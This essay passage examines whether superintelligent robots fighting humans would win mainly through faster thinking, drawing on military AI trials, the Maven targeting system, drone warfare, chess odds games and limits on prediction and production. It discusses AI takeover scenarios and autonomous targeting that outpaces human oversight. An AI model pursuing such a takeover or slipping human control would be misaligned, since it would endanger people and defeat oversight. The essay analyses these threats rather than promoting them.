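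Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is more worried than Allen and Husain. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that thousands of drones on each side might one day fight along a whole front. People would watch and could change the general instructions, but they would be too slow to step in. He fears a "flash war", which he compares to the flash crashes that trading programs have caused on stock markets. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but no one has the authority to pause a war between two armies.

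Scharre thinks the change will take several decades, mainly because armies are conservative and rarely know what works until they fight. So the rapid progress of AI since he spoke doesn't necessarily bring it much closer.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has measured how much time software saves in planning. In 2025 it held three trials, called DASH, in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked with and without AI tools. In May 2026 it linked several tools together in a larger trial called MASH.

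| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Planning | – | 7 times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, August 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
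| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked steps | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time | Analysis still under way |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from the DASH 2 figures that the software was 400 times as fast as humans. That figure compares throughput, measured in plans per minute. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from 16 minutes to eight seconds.

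Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so it took expertise to notice them. In the Air Force's own account of the trial, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Henley (2025) rates the software about as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be right, because people also make unworkable plans. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

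Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. If an officer needed two minutes per plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the people took to write their three. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and no officer could compare that many in a fight. Unless the software chooses which ones people see, most of the extra plans are useless.

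Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that by DASH 3 the software was better as well as faster. The typical gap was probably smaller than the figures suggest, because the 97 percent is for the best tool and the 48 percent is for people in general. People also had to add the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation couldn't. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, called some of the results "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but needing more work.

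The MASH result is the most useful of the four because it covers more of the job. The software spotted and classified possible targets, matched weapons to them and generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. If the software needed only seconds, as in the earlier trials, people presumably spent most of the ten minutes reading, checking and choosing, and a program that planned a thousand times faster would hardly have saved any time. This is one officer's account, and the tasks differed between trials, but the result fits the formula for the decision cycle, which predicts a much smaller gain for the whole job than for one step.

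The ten minutes don't include the time it takes to get permission. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or in a computer network. The battle manager prepares the options and a commander decides. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later DASH trial, Ohlund says the future of battle management is about more than faster reactions. He wants to give people ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer.

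### Thirteen thousand targets

The largest test in a real war came on February 28, 2026, when the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, replacing eight or nine separate systems. The software ranked targets, suggested which unit should strike each one and with what, and could draw up a new target list from damage reports within minutes.

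These functions speed up the sorting of information and much of the deciding, and they save a lot of labour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an army demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That is a hundredfold gain in output per person, but it doesn't measure how much sooner any one target was ready.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, puts the rate at about 17 a day for the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State (just over 3,000 targets in total) and 75 a day for Israel's 12-day war with Iran in 2025. Maven can't explain all of the difference, because Iran had far more air defences, factories and command posts to hit than Islamic State did, and the rate also depends on how many aircraft and missiles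 are available.

The software could apparently have gone much faster. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays press reports that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100. If that is right, US forces struck about a fifth of that number on the first day (1,000 targets) and about a fifteenth on an average day. The bottleneck had moved from listing targets to checking them, loading the weapons, flying to the place, or finding enough targets worth a missile. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about the speed of an airliner, so one fired from 900 kilometres away takes about an hour to arrive, however quickly somebody chose its target.

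Computing power could become another bottleneck. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his biggest fear was now whether his department could keep up with demand, rather than the adversary.

NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven was fully operational, and some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The aim was to improve the headquarters' picture of events and its decision cycle. However, the system's operational status doesn't show how much time it saves. NATO's 32 member states also still have to agree before the alliance goes to war.

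### Who checks the targets

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, wrote that work that once took hours or days takes seconds with AI, but that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, which sounds too fast for anyone to think about what they are approving.

But people can divide this work. If 50 teams shared the thousand targets and worked around the clock, each team would have 72 minutes per target. Officers can also review a building months before a war starts, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the reviews were hasty. But adding reviewers doesn't make any one of them decide faster about a moving missile launcher, which may drive away before they decide.

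On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from at least 156 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military compound, and preliminary findings suggest that the targeting data was about nine years out of date. In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that shortening the targeting process removed the time in which somebody would have checked the data.

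That may be true, but it's an inference about how the headquarters worked. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any role, and officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. The school's location was fixed, so the military could have avoided the strike without slowing the campaign if it had updated its maps at any time in those nine years. Correcting the map was the slowest step in the cycle, and choosing targets faster made the error more dangerous because fewer people had a reason to recheck the target.

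The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the US Congress on September 16, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is doing more of the targeting and leaving less time to intervene. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, adds that a commander may keep full formal authority while algorithms determine which targets and options the commander sees.

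These critics and the advocates of speed face the same tradeoff between acting quickly and catching mistakes. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen causes almost no delay but catches almost no mistakes. To notice that a map is out of date, the officer has to look for newer evidence, which takes time. Working with allies adds another step, because NATO practice lets a country play a "red card" and refuse to take part in a strike that breaks its own rules. Oktenli points out that this right is worthless if nobody has time to use it. China's army may have even longer delays because its commanders, according to Kania, are reluctant to let subordinates decide. She thinks AI could appeal to them as a way to bypass people they don't trust.

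### Drones and a front that barely moves

More drones have been used in combat in Ukraine than in any earlier war, but people still make most of the decisions. Scharre said in 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were at the front, with people controlling most of them remotely and hardly any working together. By September 2026 both sides were rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*.

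Much of that autonomy covers only the last part of a flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link between the pilot and the drone, and software can then keep the drone on the target the pilot chose. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The gain comes from the communicating stage of the cycle, where a lost link used to end the attack before the drone arrived, and has little to do with faster thinking.

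Drones have also made sensing much faster, but Scharre says the front has become more static, partly because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them from above and preparing. This is the opposite of what hyperwar would lead us to expect. Faster sensing on both sides has made troop movement the bottleneck. A staff that planned an assault in eight seconds would still need hours or days to bring up the soldiers, with the enemy watching the whole time.

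Ukraine had more success at sea. It sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars, using small explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions altogether. The boats succeeded because they were cheap and hard to stop, and a slow-thinking side can build such boats as well as a fast-thinking one.

### Minutes to spread, months to prepare

Scharre expects AI to change cyberwarfare soonest, because programs don't need fuel or roads and attacks already move at machine speed. Single actions can move that fast. In January 2003, a program called the Slammer worm, which copied itself from computer to computer, reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

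Hacking campaigns against a chosen target are much slower. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by attacking three power companies within half an hour of each other. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Engineers restored the power within hours by operating the equipment manually.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist then at ETH Zurich, explained this pattern in his 2021 paper *The Subversive Trilemma*, which examines five Russian operations against Ukraine. An attacker wants speed, heavy damage and control over the effects, but improving one tends to make the others worse. An intruder who hurries is more likely to get caught or to break the wrong thing. So the tactical actions take seconds or minutes, while the operational work of getting into a particular system and learning how it behaves takes months.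 The strategic choice of whether to attack can take longer, since leaders have to consider retaliation and may prefer to save a secret way in for a more important operation.

Machines could shorten much of the preparation. Scharre notes that people designed each version of the Conficker worm, whereas future malware might adapt by itself. But some of the months are spent waiting for the target's staff to do something, for a suspicious defender to lose interest, or for the moment when a power cut would help an advance on the ground. Thinking a million times faster wouldn't shorten these waits. A program could prepare against a thousand targets at once so that one was always ready, but each target would still take as long. Letting a machine make the strategic choice wouldn't remove the reasons for hesitating either, because a machine with any interest in the outcome would also have to consider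 how the enemy would respond.

### When a fast decision is a bad one

Automatic air defences like those on Aegis warships have existed since the 1980s, though armed forces have seldom let them fire by themselves in war. Relying on speed has led forces to kill people on their own side. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that errors like these multiply when commanders have only seconds to decide. One of the paper's examples, the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, doesn't fit this argument. Mackiewicz attributes the strike to software that misread a car's movements, but the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication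 among people who had plenty of time, having followed the car for about eight hours.

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In 1983 a warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov decided that it was a false alarm, because a real attack would have involved many more. Scharre doubts that an AI would have done the same, because it would have no examples of a real surprise attack to learn from and AI often does badly in situations unlike its training. But Petrov had only minutes to decide, so slowness wasn't his advantage. He considered whether the reported attack made sense, which the warning system couldn't do. A superintelligent machine might do this too, and sooner, so the example is an argument only against fast machines with poor judgement.

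Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, raised the opposing worry. He asked how America should respond if its competitors used machines like those in the *Terminator* films, and the machines made bad decisions but made them faster. An army that keeps a person in every decision might then lose to one that doesn't, and fear of this could push both sides to take people out of decisions, even if neither wanted to.

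Whether Work would be right depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a careful side decides correctly 95 percent of the time, while a fast side is right only 70 percent of the time but makes five decisions for every one of its opponent's. Each right decision gains one point and each mistake loses c points. For every decision the careful side makes, it scores 0.95 − 0.05c on average and the fast side scores 5 × (0.7 − 0.3c), so the fast side does better if a mistake loses less than about 1.8 points. Firing at a decoy wastes one missile, which is well below that threshold. Mistaking a false alarm for a nuclear attack is so far above the threshold that no amount of extra speed could make up for the mistake.

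The case for removing people is strong for defending a ship against missiles but very weak for deciding whether to start or widen a war. Scharre says American officers generally want a human in the loop, although official policy doesn't require one. He also thinks armies can choose how to use the technology, and that finding the best use for a new weapon has usually mattered more than having it first. If Scharre is right, competitors might gain less from making bad decisions quickly than Work feared.

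### Why robots would be a different enemy

In Iran and Ukraine, both sides had human commanders, and much of the delay came from staff who checked plans, officers who gave permission and governments that hesitated. Robots fighting for themselves would not have to wait for any of them. They could check their own plans, and if their judgement were good enough, the ten minutes per tasking that remained in the MASH trial might shrink to seconds. In that respect, recent wars probably understate how much a robot army would gain from speed. Robots would still have to fly, load and wait for reinforcements, and the static front in Ukraine suggests how long that could take under constant observation.

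The United States had faster software, but it also had stealth bombers, cruise missiles and satellites, so we can't tell from its success in hitting targets how much Maven contributed. The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier American attack on Iran, in June 2025, when seven B-2 bombers struck two nuclear sites and a submarine fired missiles at a third. Oktenli stresses that planners had settled the main choices over several years, including the design of a bomb for deeply buried targets. The crews had very little left to decide. A second group of bombers flew the other way as a decoy, and according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, no Iranian fighters took off.

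Iran's defenders failed to stop an attack that human planners had spent years preparing. Faster thinking might have helped the defenders recognize the decoy, but they would still have needed radar that could detect the bombers. However, planning a single night's raid is much easier than running a 38-day campaign, and nobody could prepare every strike of a long war so thoroughly.

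## What faster thinking cannot obtain by itself

A defender of the sufficiency claim could object that recent wars tell us little about unlimited speed, because humans commanded both sides. To help people imagine a much larger gap in speed, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses a video of passengers on a station platform, slowed down so much that it almost looks like a photograph. Critch put the slowdown at about 100 times, though a viewer calculated from the frame rates that it was closer to 26. Critch argues that because transistors switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire, digital minds might one day see us much as we see plants or rocks. Critch then asks viewers to imagine such minds making decisions all over the world for a year, which would be ten million years to them, and things still turning out well for humans.

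The figure of ten million comes from clock speeds, which are a poor guide to thinking speed, but we can assume any speed when testing whether speed alone would be enough for the robots to win. At ten million times human speed, a mind would see a person walk about half a millimetre in what felt like an hour.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that such minds would never need to sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. They argue that even small advantages in science, technology and planning have let some groups of people dominate others, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Like Omdurman, this is an awkward example for the claim that faster thinking is enough. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with steel, horses, cannon, tens of thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, not with faster thinking.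 But the conquest shows that a small force can win against a much larger society, and a faster mind might sooner invent technology that gives it a similar advantage.

### Fast minds in a slow world

The best-known objection comes from the programmer Nikita Sokolsky. His *Contra EY* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence could kill everyone with technology it invented. Sokolsky accepts that the machine would be far cleverer than people and would work around the clock. But he argues that it would still need trial and error, factories, supply chains and, for a long time, human labor, and that it would have to wait for all of these however fast it thought.

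The slow-motion video has the same problem. A mind running ten million times faster than a human's would see its own robots as motionless as the people. If a robot fired a rifle, the bullet would seem to move about 30 centimetres an hour and take more than a month to reach a target 300 metres away. One of Critch's readers pointed out that faster movement also takes disproportionately more energy. A drone flying 100 times as fast has 10,000 times the kinetic energy, and existing drones couldn't survive speeds close to that.

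Another reader thought people could hide their plans from a fast machine by meeting offline. Someone replied by comparing this to a war in which one side gets only four days a year, but also gets a perfectly secure room for its discussions. Most people would rather have the other 361 days. That's a fair reply to anyone who thinks speed is worthless, but a side with all 365 days could still lose if its enemy had far more weapons or knew something it didn't.

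### Secrets and small clues

Suppose a human commander draws lots to choose one of 1,024 villages as a headquarters, and nobody reveals the choice. A robot's first guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, however long it thinks. To identify the village with certainty, it needs ten bits of evidence, because each bit can at best halve the number of villages left.

Codes can protect a secret in the same way. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secure if the sender combines it with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. If the message had six letters, a machine with unlimited speed could try every key, but it would get every possible six-letter message, and the results would not show whether the sender wrote "ATTACK" or "DEFEND".

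Most modern codes use much shorter keys, and a machine with unlimited speed could break many of them by trying every key. A machine with limited speed gains much less, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A codebreaker who searches a million times faster can break keys only about 20 bits longer. The other side can cancel that advantage by using longer keys, unless the codebreaker finds a flaw that makes the search unnecessary.

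People rarely decide by drawing lots, though, and they nearly always leave traces. *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, suggests how much a good enough mind could learn from such traces. In the story's world, the average person is about as clever as a very bright student in ours, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars start to flicker in a pattern carrying one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, or roughly half a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs. They work out that the data form a picture of a world with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that, and by then they have a good theory of how things move there.

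Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but he thinks it is far beyond what humans have reached.

Thinking of a theory is easier than knowing that it is true. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Over that distance, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by about one part in a billion. That difference is smaller than an atom, and no webcam could detect it. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that general relativity might not be the machine's leading hypothesis. Likewise, a robot general that saw three trucks on a road could think of every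 plan the humans might have and still not know which was the real one.

The end of the story also depends on an enormous difference in speed. The people discover that they live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and they outwit them in three alien days. Those days last half a billion years for the people, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. If they were only a million times faster, the same amount of thinking would take 500 years of the aliens' time. Even at the higher speed, the people need the aliens' network, laboratories and hands to get anything done, and they learn far more from the aliens' published experiments than the aliens had. Since Yudkowsky also makes the people cleverer than the aliens, their victory isn't evidence about speed alone.

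An army needs some knowledge that nobody has written down. A Nautilus critique of the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner calls this tacit knowledge and adds that video doesn't capture every property of a physical object. It argues that a computer "can't learn from what isn't there". A mechanic, for example, knows how much force will snap a rusty bolt. Robots could learn this by turning bolts, and one robot could share what it learned with all the others. But one of them would still have to turn a bolt first, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten the time that takes.

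### How far ahead anyone can see

A mind with unlimited speed might seem able to calculate the whole course of a war in advance. In many systems it couldn't, because small errors in what it knows about the present grow until they swamp the forecast. Systems that behave like this are called chaotic. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the forecast horizon,

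T = d × log₂(E/e₀).

The weather is the standard example. If a forecast's temperature error starts at half a degree and doubles every two days, it reaches eight degrees after four doublings, or eight days. Suppose the forecast is useless at that point. With measurements a thousand times as precise, the error could double about ten more times first, so the forecast would be useful for 28 days. Measurements a million times as precise would extend that to 48 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

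Computing speed doesn't appear in the formula. A faster computer can run a more detailed model, which helps if the model contributes to the error. Once the model is perfect, more speed only delivers the same eight-day forecast sooner. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Normandy landings went ahead during it. German forecasters, who had far fewer reports from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to last. They needed more weather ships, and thinking faster about the reports they had would probably not have helped much.

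*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who concludes from limits like these that there is probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be. The paper replies that such limits may be real but far above human ability. Its best evidence is a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Russian forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv by a certain date. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away. They also beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

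Better thinking can sometimes make up for missing information. But as in Feynman's case, the superforecasters' advantage presumably came from better methods, not faster neurons. They were good at breaking a question into parts and asking what would have to happen for the answer to be yes.

War is probably less predictable than chess but more predictable than the weather. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared it to poker because in both, a good move reliably improves your chances but can still lose.

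Fast minds can also get around the limits of prediction because they don't need to look as far ahead. A robot that can change direction within a tenth of a second only has to predict where a soldier will be a tenth of a second from now. But firing a shell that spends 30 seconds in the air requires a 30-second forecast, and sending a convoy on a two-day trip requires a two-day forecast. Unpredictability therefore protects humans most from the robots' slowest actions, such as moving large forces and building new weapons.

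### Chess with missing pieces

Even a machine that had solved chess by search would lose from a lost position against an opponent who made no mistakes. But humans make many mistakes, so how much material can a much better player give up and still win?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and volunteers have trained versions to start with pieces missing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on computers at home, describes a November 2025 tournament in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela started 31 games without a rook, against 17 humans ranging from good club players to an International Master, the title below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, the pace of games that last a few minutes, against up to 12 of them at once. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost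 five.

Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program. Leela won by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooked something. The humans who won found ways to simplify the game, as an army with more troops might refuse a battle of manoeuvre. Many players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, which makes Leela's result more impressive.

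| Leela gives up | Opponent | Human's time for the game | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | 17 players in the Jerusalem tournament | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
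| Its queen, for a knight | A leading grandmaster, Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

The account of the match against Lenderman comes from *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), on the project's website. The queen-for-knight games were part of a public challenge in March 2026, which Kaufman describes in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 games in a row. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds allowed, and only Xiong achieved such a score. Most of the others didn't come close, although they started with an advantage so large that a strong human opponent would normally resign.

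Better play can make up for a lot of missing material, but Leela still had most of its army in all these games. Chess players usually count a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five and a bishop or knight as three, which makes a full set of pieces without the king worth 39. A side without its queen has 30, so its opponent's advantage is only 1.3 to one, far less than ten to one. Chess is also an imperfect model of war, because neither side can bring up reserves and only one piece moves at a time.

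The grandmasters' results are better evidence for the explanation claim. With only a few minutes per game, players from the world's top 50 started a rook ahead and still lost heavily. Kaufman estimates that at the slow pace of the Jerusalem tournament, a player rated about 2,400 would break even with Leela at the same handicap. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2,714, so if he is right, they should win clearly at that pace, scoring about 86 percent.

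In a game of 60 moves, the slow pace gives a player about 24 times as long as the fast one. Kaufman estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points, or roughly 130 for each doubling. That is far more than the 35 to 50 points Gobet and Simon found for Kasparov. The estimate is rough because different people played the slow and fast games. But a player with extra material may gain more from time than one who starts level, because careful play is often enough to win. Humans who outnumbered the robots could be in the same position, losing only because they had to decide too quickly.

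### Building the army

If the robots began a war outnumbered, they could try to build more robots. A force that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. If it doubles every year, it needs ten years to grow about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024).

A year is a realistic doubling time for production in a rich country in a hurry. The United States built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, so annual production doubled roughly every 11 months. It did this largely by converting car plants, hiring millions of workers and building new factories.

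Better design can shorten the doubling time, and design is a kind of thinking. Suppose a machine invents a robot factory that doubles its output every six months instead of every year, but needs a year to build and test the first one. Output then grows a thousandfold in six years instead of ten. If the humans start with ten times as many weapons and double them every year, the robots catch up about three years and four months after the new factories open. So faster thinking could decide a long war by speeding up production, if the robots survived the first few years.

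Some people expect far shorter doubling times. In the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay arguing against a sudden takeover by AI, one reader suggests that tiny self-copying machines could double about every 100 seconds, which would give thousandfold growth in 17 minutes. Another replies that some raw materials are spread so thinly that the machines would have to process a sea's worth of water to collect enough. Bacteria can double in about 20 minutes while they have plenty of food, so fast doubling is physically possible, at least for something very small. Nobody knows whether anyone could design a fighting machine that grows like that, and the design would still have to be built.

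The essay argues that new technology needs experiments on real objects, and that faster computers don't speed these up. It also doubts that simulations could replace most of them, since the calculations would be far too large. This is a serious problem for a machine that is merely fast. Describing the exact state of 300 interacting particles, each with only two possible states, can take about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra particle doubles the count, so extra speed helps as little as it does against longer encryption keys. Scientists get further with approximations, but they need experiments to find out where the approximations fail.

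A machine with unlimited speed could run a simulation of any size, but it would still have to know the right laws and the state of whatever it was simulating. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary chemistry very well, so the machine might develop a better battery almost entirely by calculation, but it couldn't calculate whether a particular factory had a cracked pipe.

Sokolsky looks at how long people took to turn inventions into useful products. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Vaccines based on mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, took 36 years from the first laboratory work to mass production. People move much faster when they can build on earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists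 read the virus's genetic code. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before its robots could run their own supply chains.

That figure is probably too high. As one of Sokolsky's readers pointed out, inventors had abandoned some of these technologies for years, and others had to wait for better materials. A superintelligence would also start with everything people already know, so many of its projects might look more like the P-80 than the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Another reader thought humans would have barely a year. Robots have also improved a great deal since 2022, when the ones Sokolsky cited had batteries that lasted 90 minutes. And if an army of superintelligent robots already exists, someone must have built factories for them.

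But losses would be slow to replace. According to a comment that Sokolsky quotes, a new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product. A plant that has been running for a while turns out chips every day, so the delay matters most when the robots want a new design. They could finish the drawings in a second and then wait months for the first chip. According to the same comment, a superintelligence might cut the wait to ten weeks or even one, but it would first have to build new machines.

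### Eighty-eight hours and four years

Two results from September 2026 show that faster thinking helps with some problems much more than with others. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof by its AI agents that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down, with the fluid reaching infinite speed. Whether this could happen was one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says it had been open for about 90 years. According to figures from OpenAI that Willison quotes, the agents found the solution in about 88 hours and needed another 17 to turn it into a form that a computer could check.

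The following day, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company had found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which is about 350 times as long as the agents spent on their solution. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, that finding a drug candidate takes nine to 18 months, but that after that the company moves no faster than other drug developers.

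The agents had everything they needed for the proof at the start, and a computer could check each step. To learn whether rentosertib works, doctors have to wait and see whether patients' lungs get worse more slowly. They can treat more patients at once, but watching a thousand patients for a day can't replace watching one patient for years. Some of the time goes to recruitment and official approval, which a robot army could skip at its own risk.

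The quick proof was also mostly due to the number of agents and their skill at mathematics, rather than their serial speed. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take an expert typist some 1,500 years without a break. If roughly 10,000 agents shared the work throughout the 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, slightly fewer than GPT-6 Astra produces for an ordinary user. At that rate, one agent would have written only as much as the typist could in eight weeks of nonstop typing.

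The 88 hours may also leave out some human thinking. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent months on the problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work.

The proof changes very little for engineers. In Kovac (2026), *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, specialists explain that they already treat the equations as an approximation, and that the equations break down in a situation too contrived to matter to an aircraft. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company, says a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, with about half the time and money going on physical prototypes and wind tunnels. If thinking were instant but this testing took as long as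 before, development would still take five years. But Beroz blames poor simulation software for the amount of testing required, so a superintelligence that wrote better software could shorten the testing too.

Military problems can be sorted by what the robots would have to wait for:

| Problem | What the robots would have to wait for |
|---|---|
| Breaking a code that has a short key | Nothing, once they have intercepted a message |
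| Scheduling trucks and fuel | Reports on roads and stocks |
| Planning an attack | Scouts, and then the enemy's response |
| Testing a new vehicle | Wear and breakdowns |
| Finding out whether a new tactic works | A battle |
| Replacing lost robots | Materials, factories and transport |

Codes and schedules are the most like the Navier–Stokes problem, since the robots could check an answer by computation alone. Planning an attack is only partly like it, because a machine can instantly confirm that every truck has enough fuel but not that the enemy will be where the plan expects. The last three problems are more like the drug trial. Robots could still make better use of tests by choosing the most informative ones, running many at once and sharing the results. They would learn more from each battle than their enemy did, and would need fewer battles to learn the same lesson.

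If the robots wanted a surrender instead of a massacre, they would have to wait for a human government to meet, argue and give the order. In August 1945, Japan's leaders took nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima to announce their surrender.

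## Whether the robots would still win without their speed

If the robots win, their faster thinking explains the win only if they would have lost without it. *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022), a philosophy blog post, gives the example of a philosopher who wonders why a friend bought a house when the philosopher didn't. The friend has a better-paid job, which explains the difference only because she wouldn't have bought a house if she had been a philosopher too. The friend also has black shoes while the philosopher has red ones, but this doesn't explain the purchase, because she would have bought the house even if her shoes had been red.

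### How to tell whether speed made the difference

The philosopher of science James Woodward built a theory of explanation around this kind of question. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

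According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a change made to test a cause must affect the outcome only through that cause and must leave the other causes alone. Giving someone a drug can break this rule, because people sometimes recover faster just from knowing that they are being treated. Slowing down the robots could break it too, because if their minds ran 10,000 times more slowly, the same chips could run 10,000 times as many of them. If the robots used the spare chips this way and still won, we would learn little about speed, because their numbers would have changed as well. A clean test would change only the robots' speed and keep their numbers, weapons and knowledge the same.

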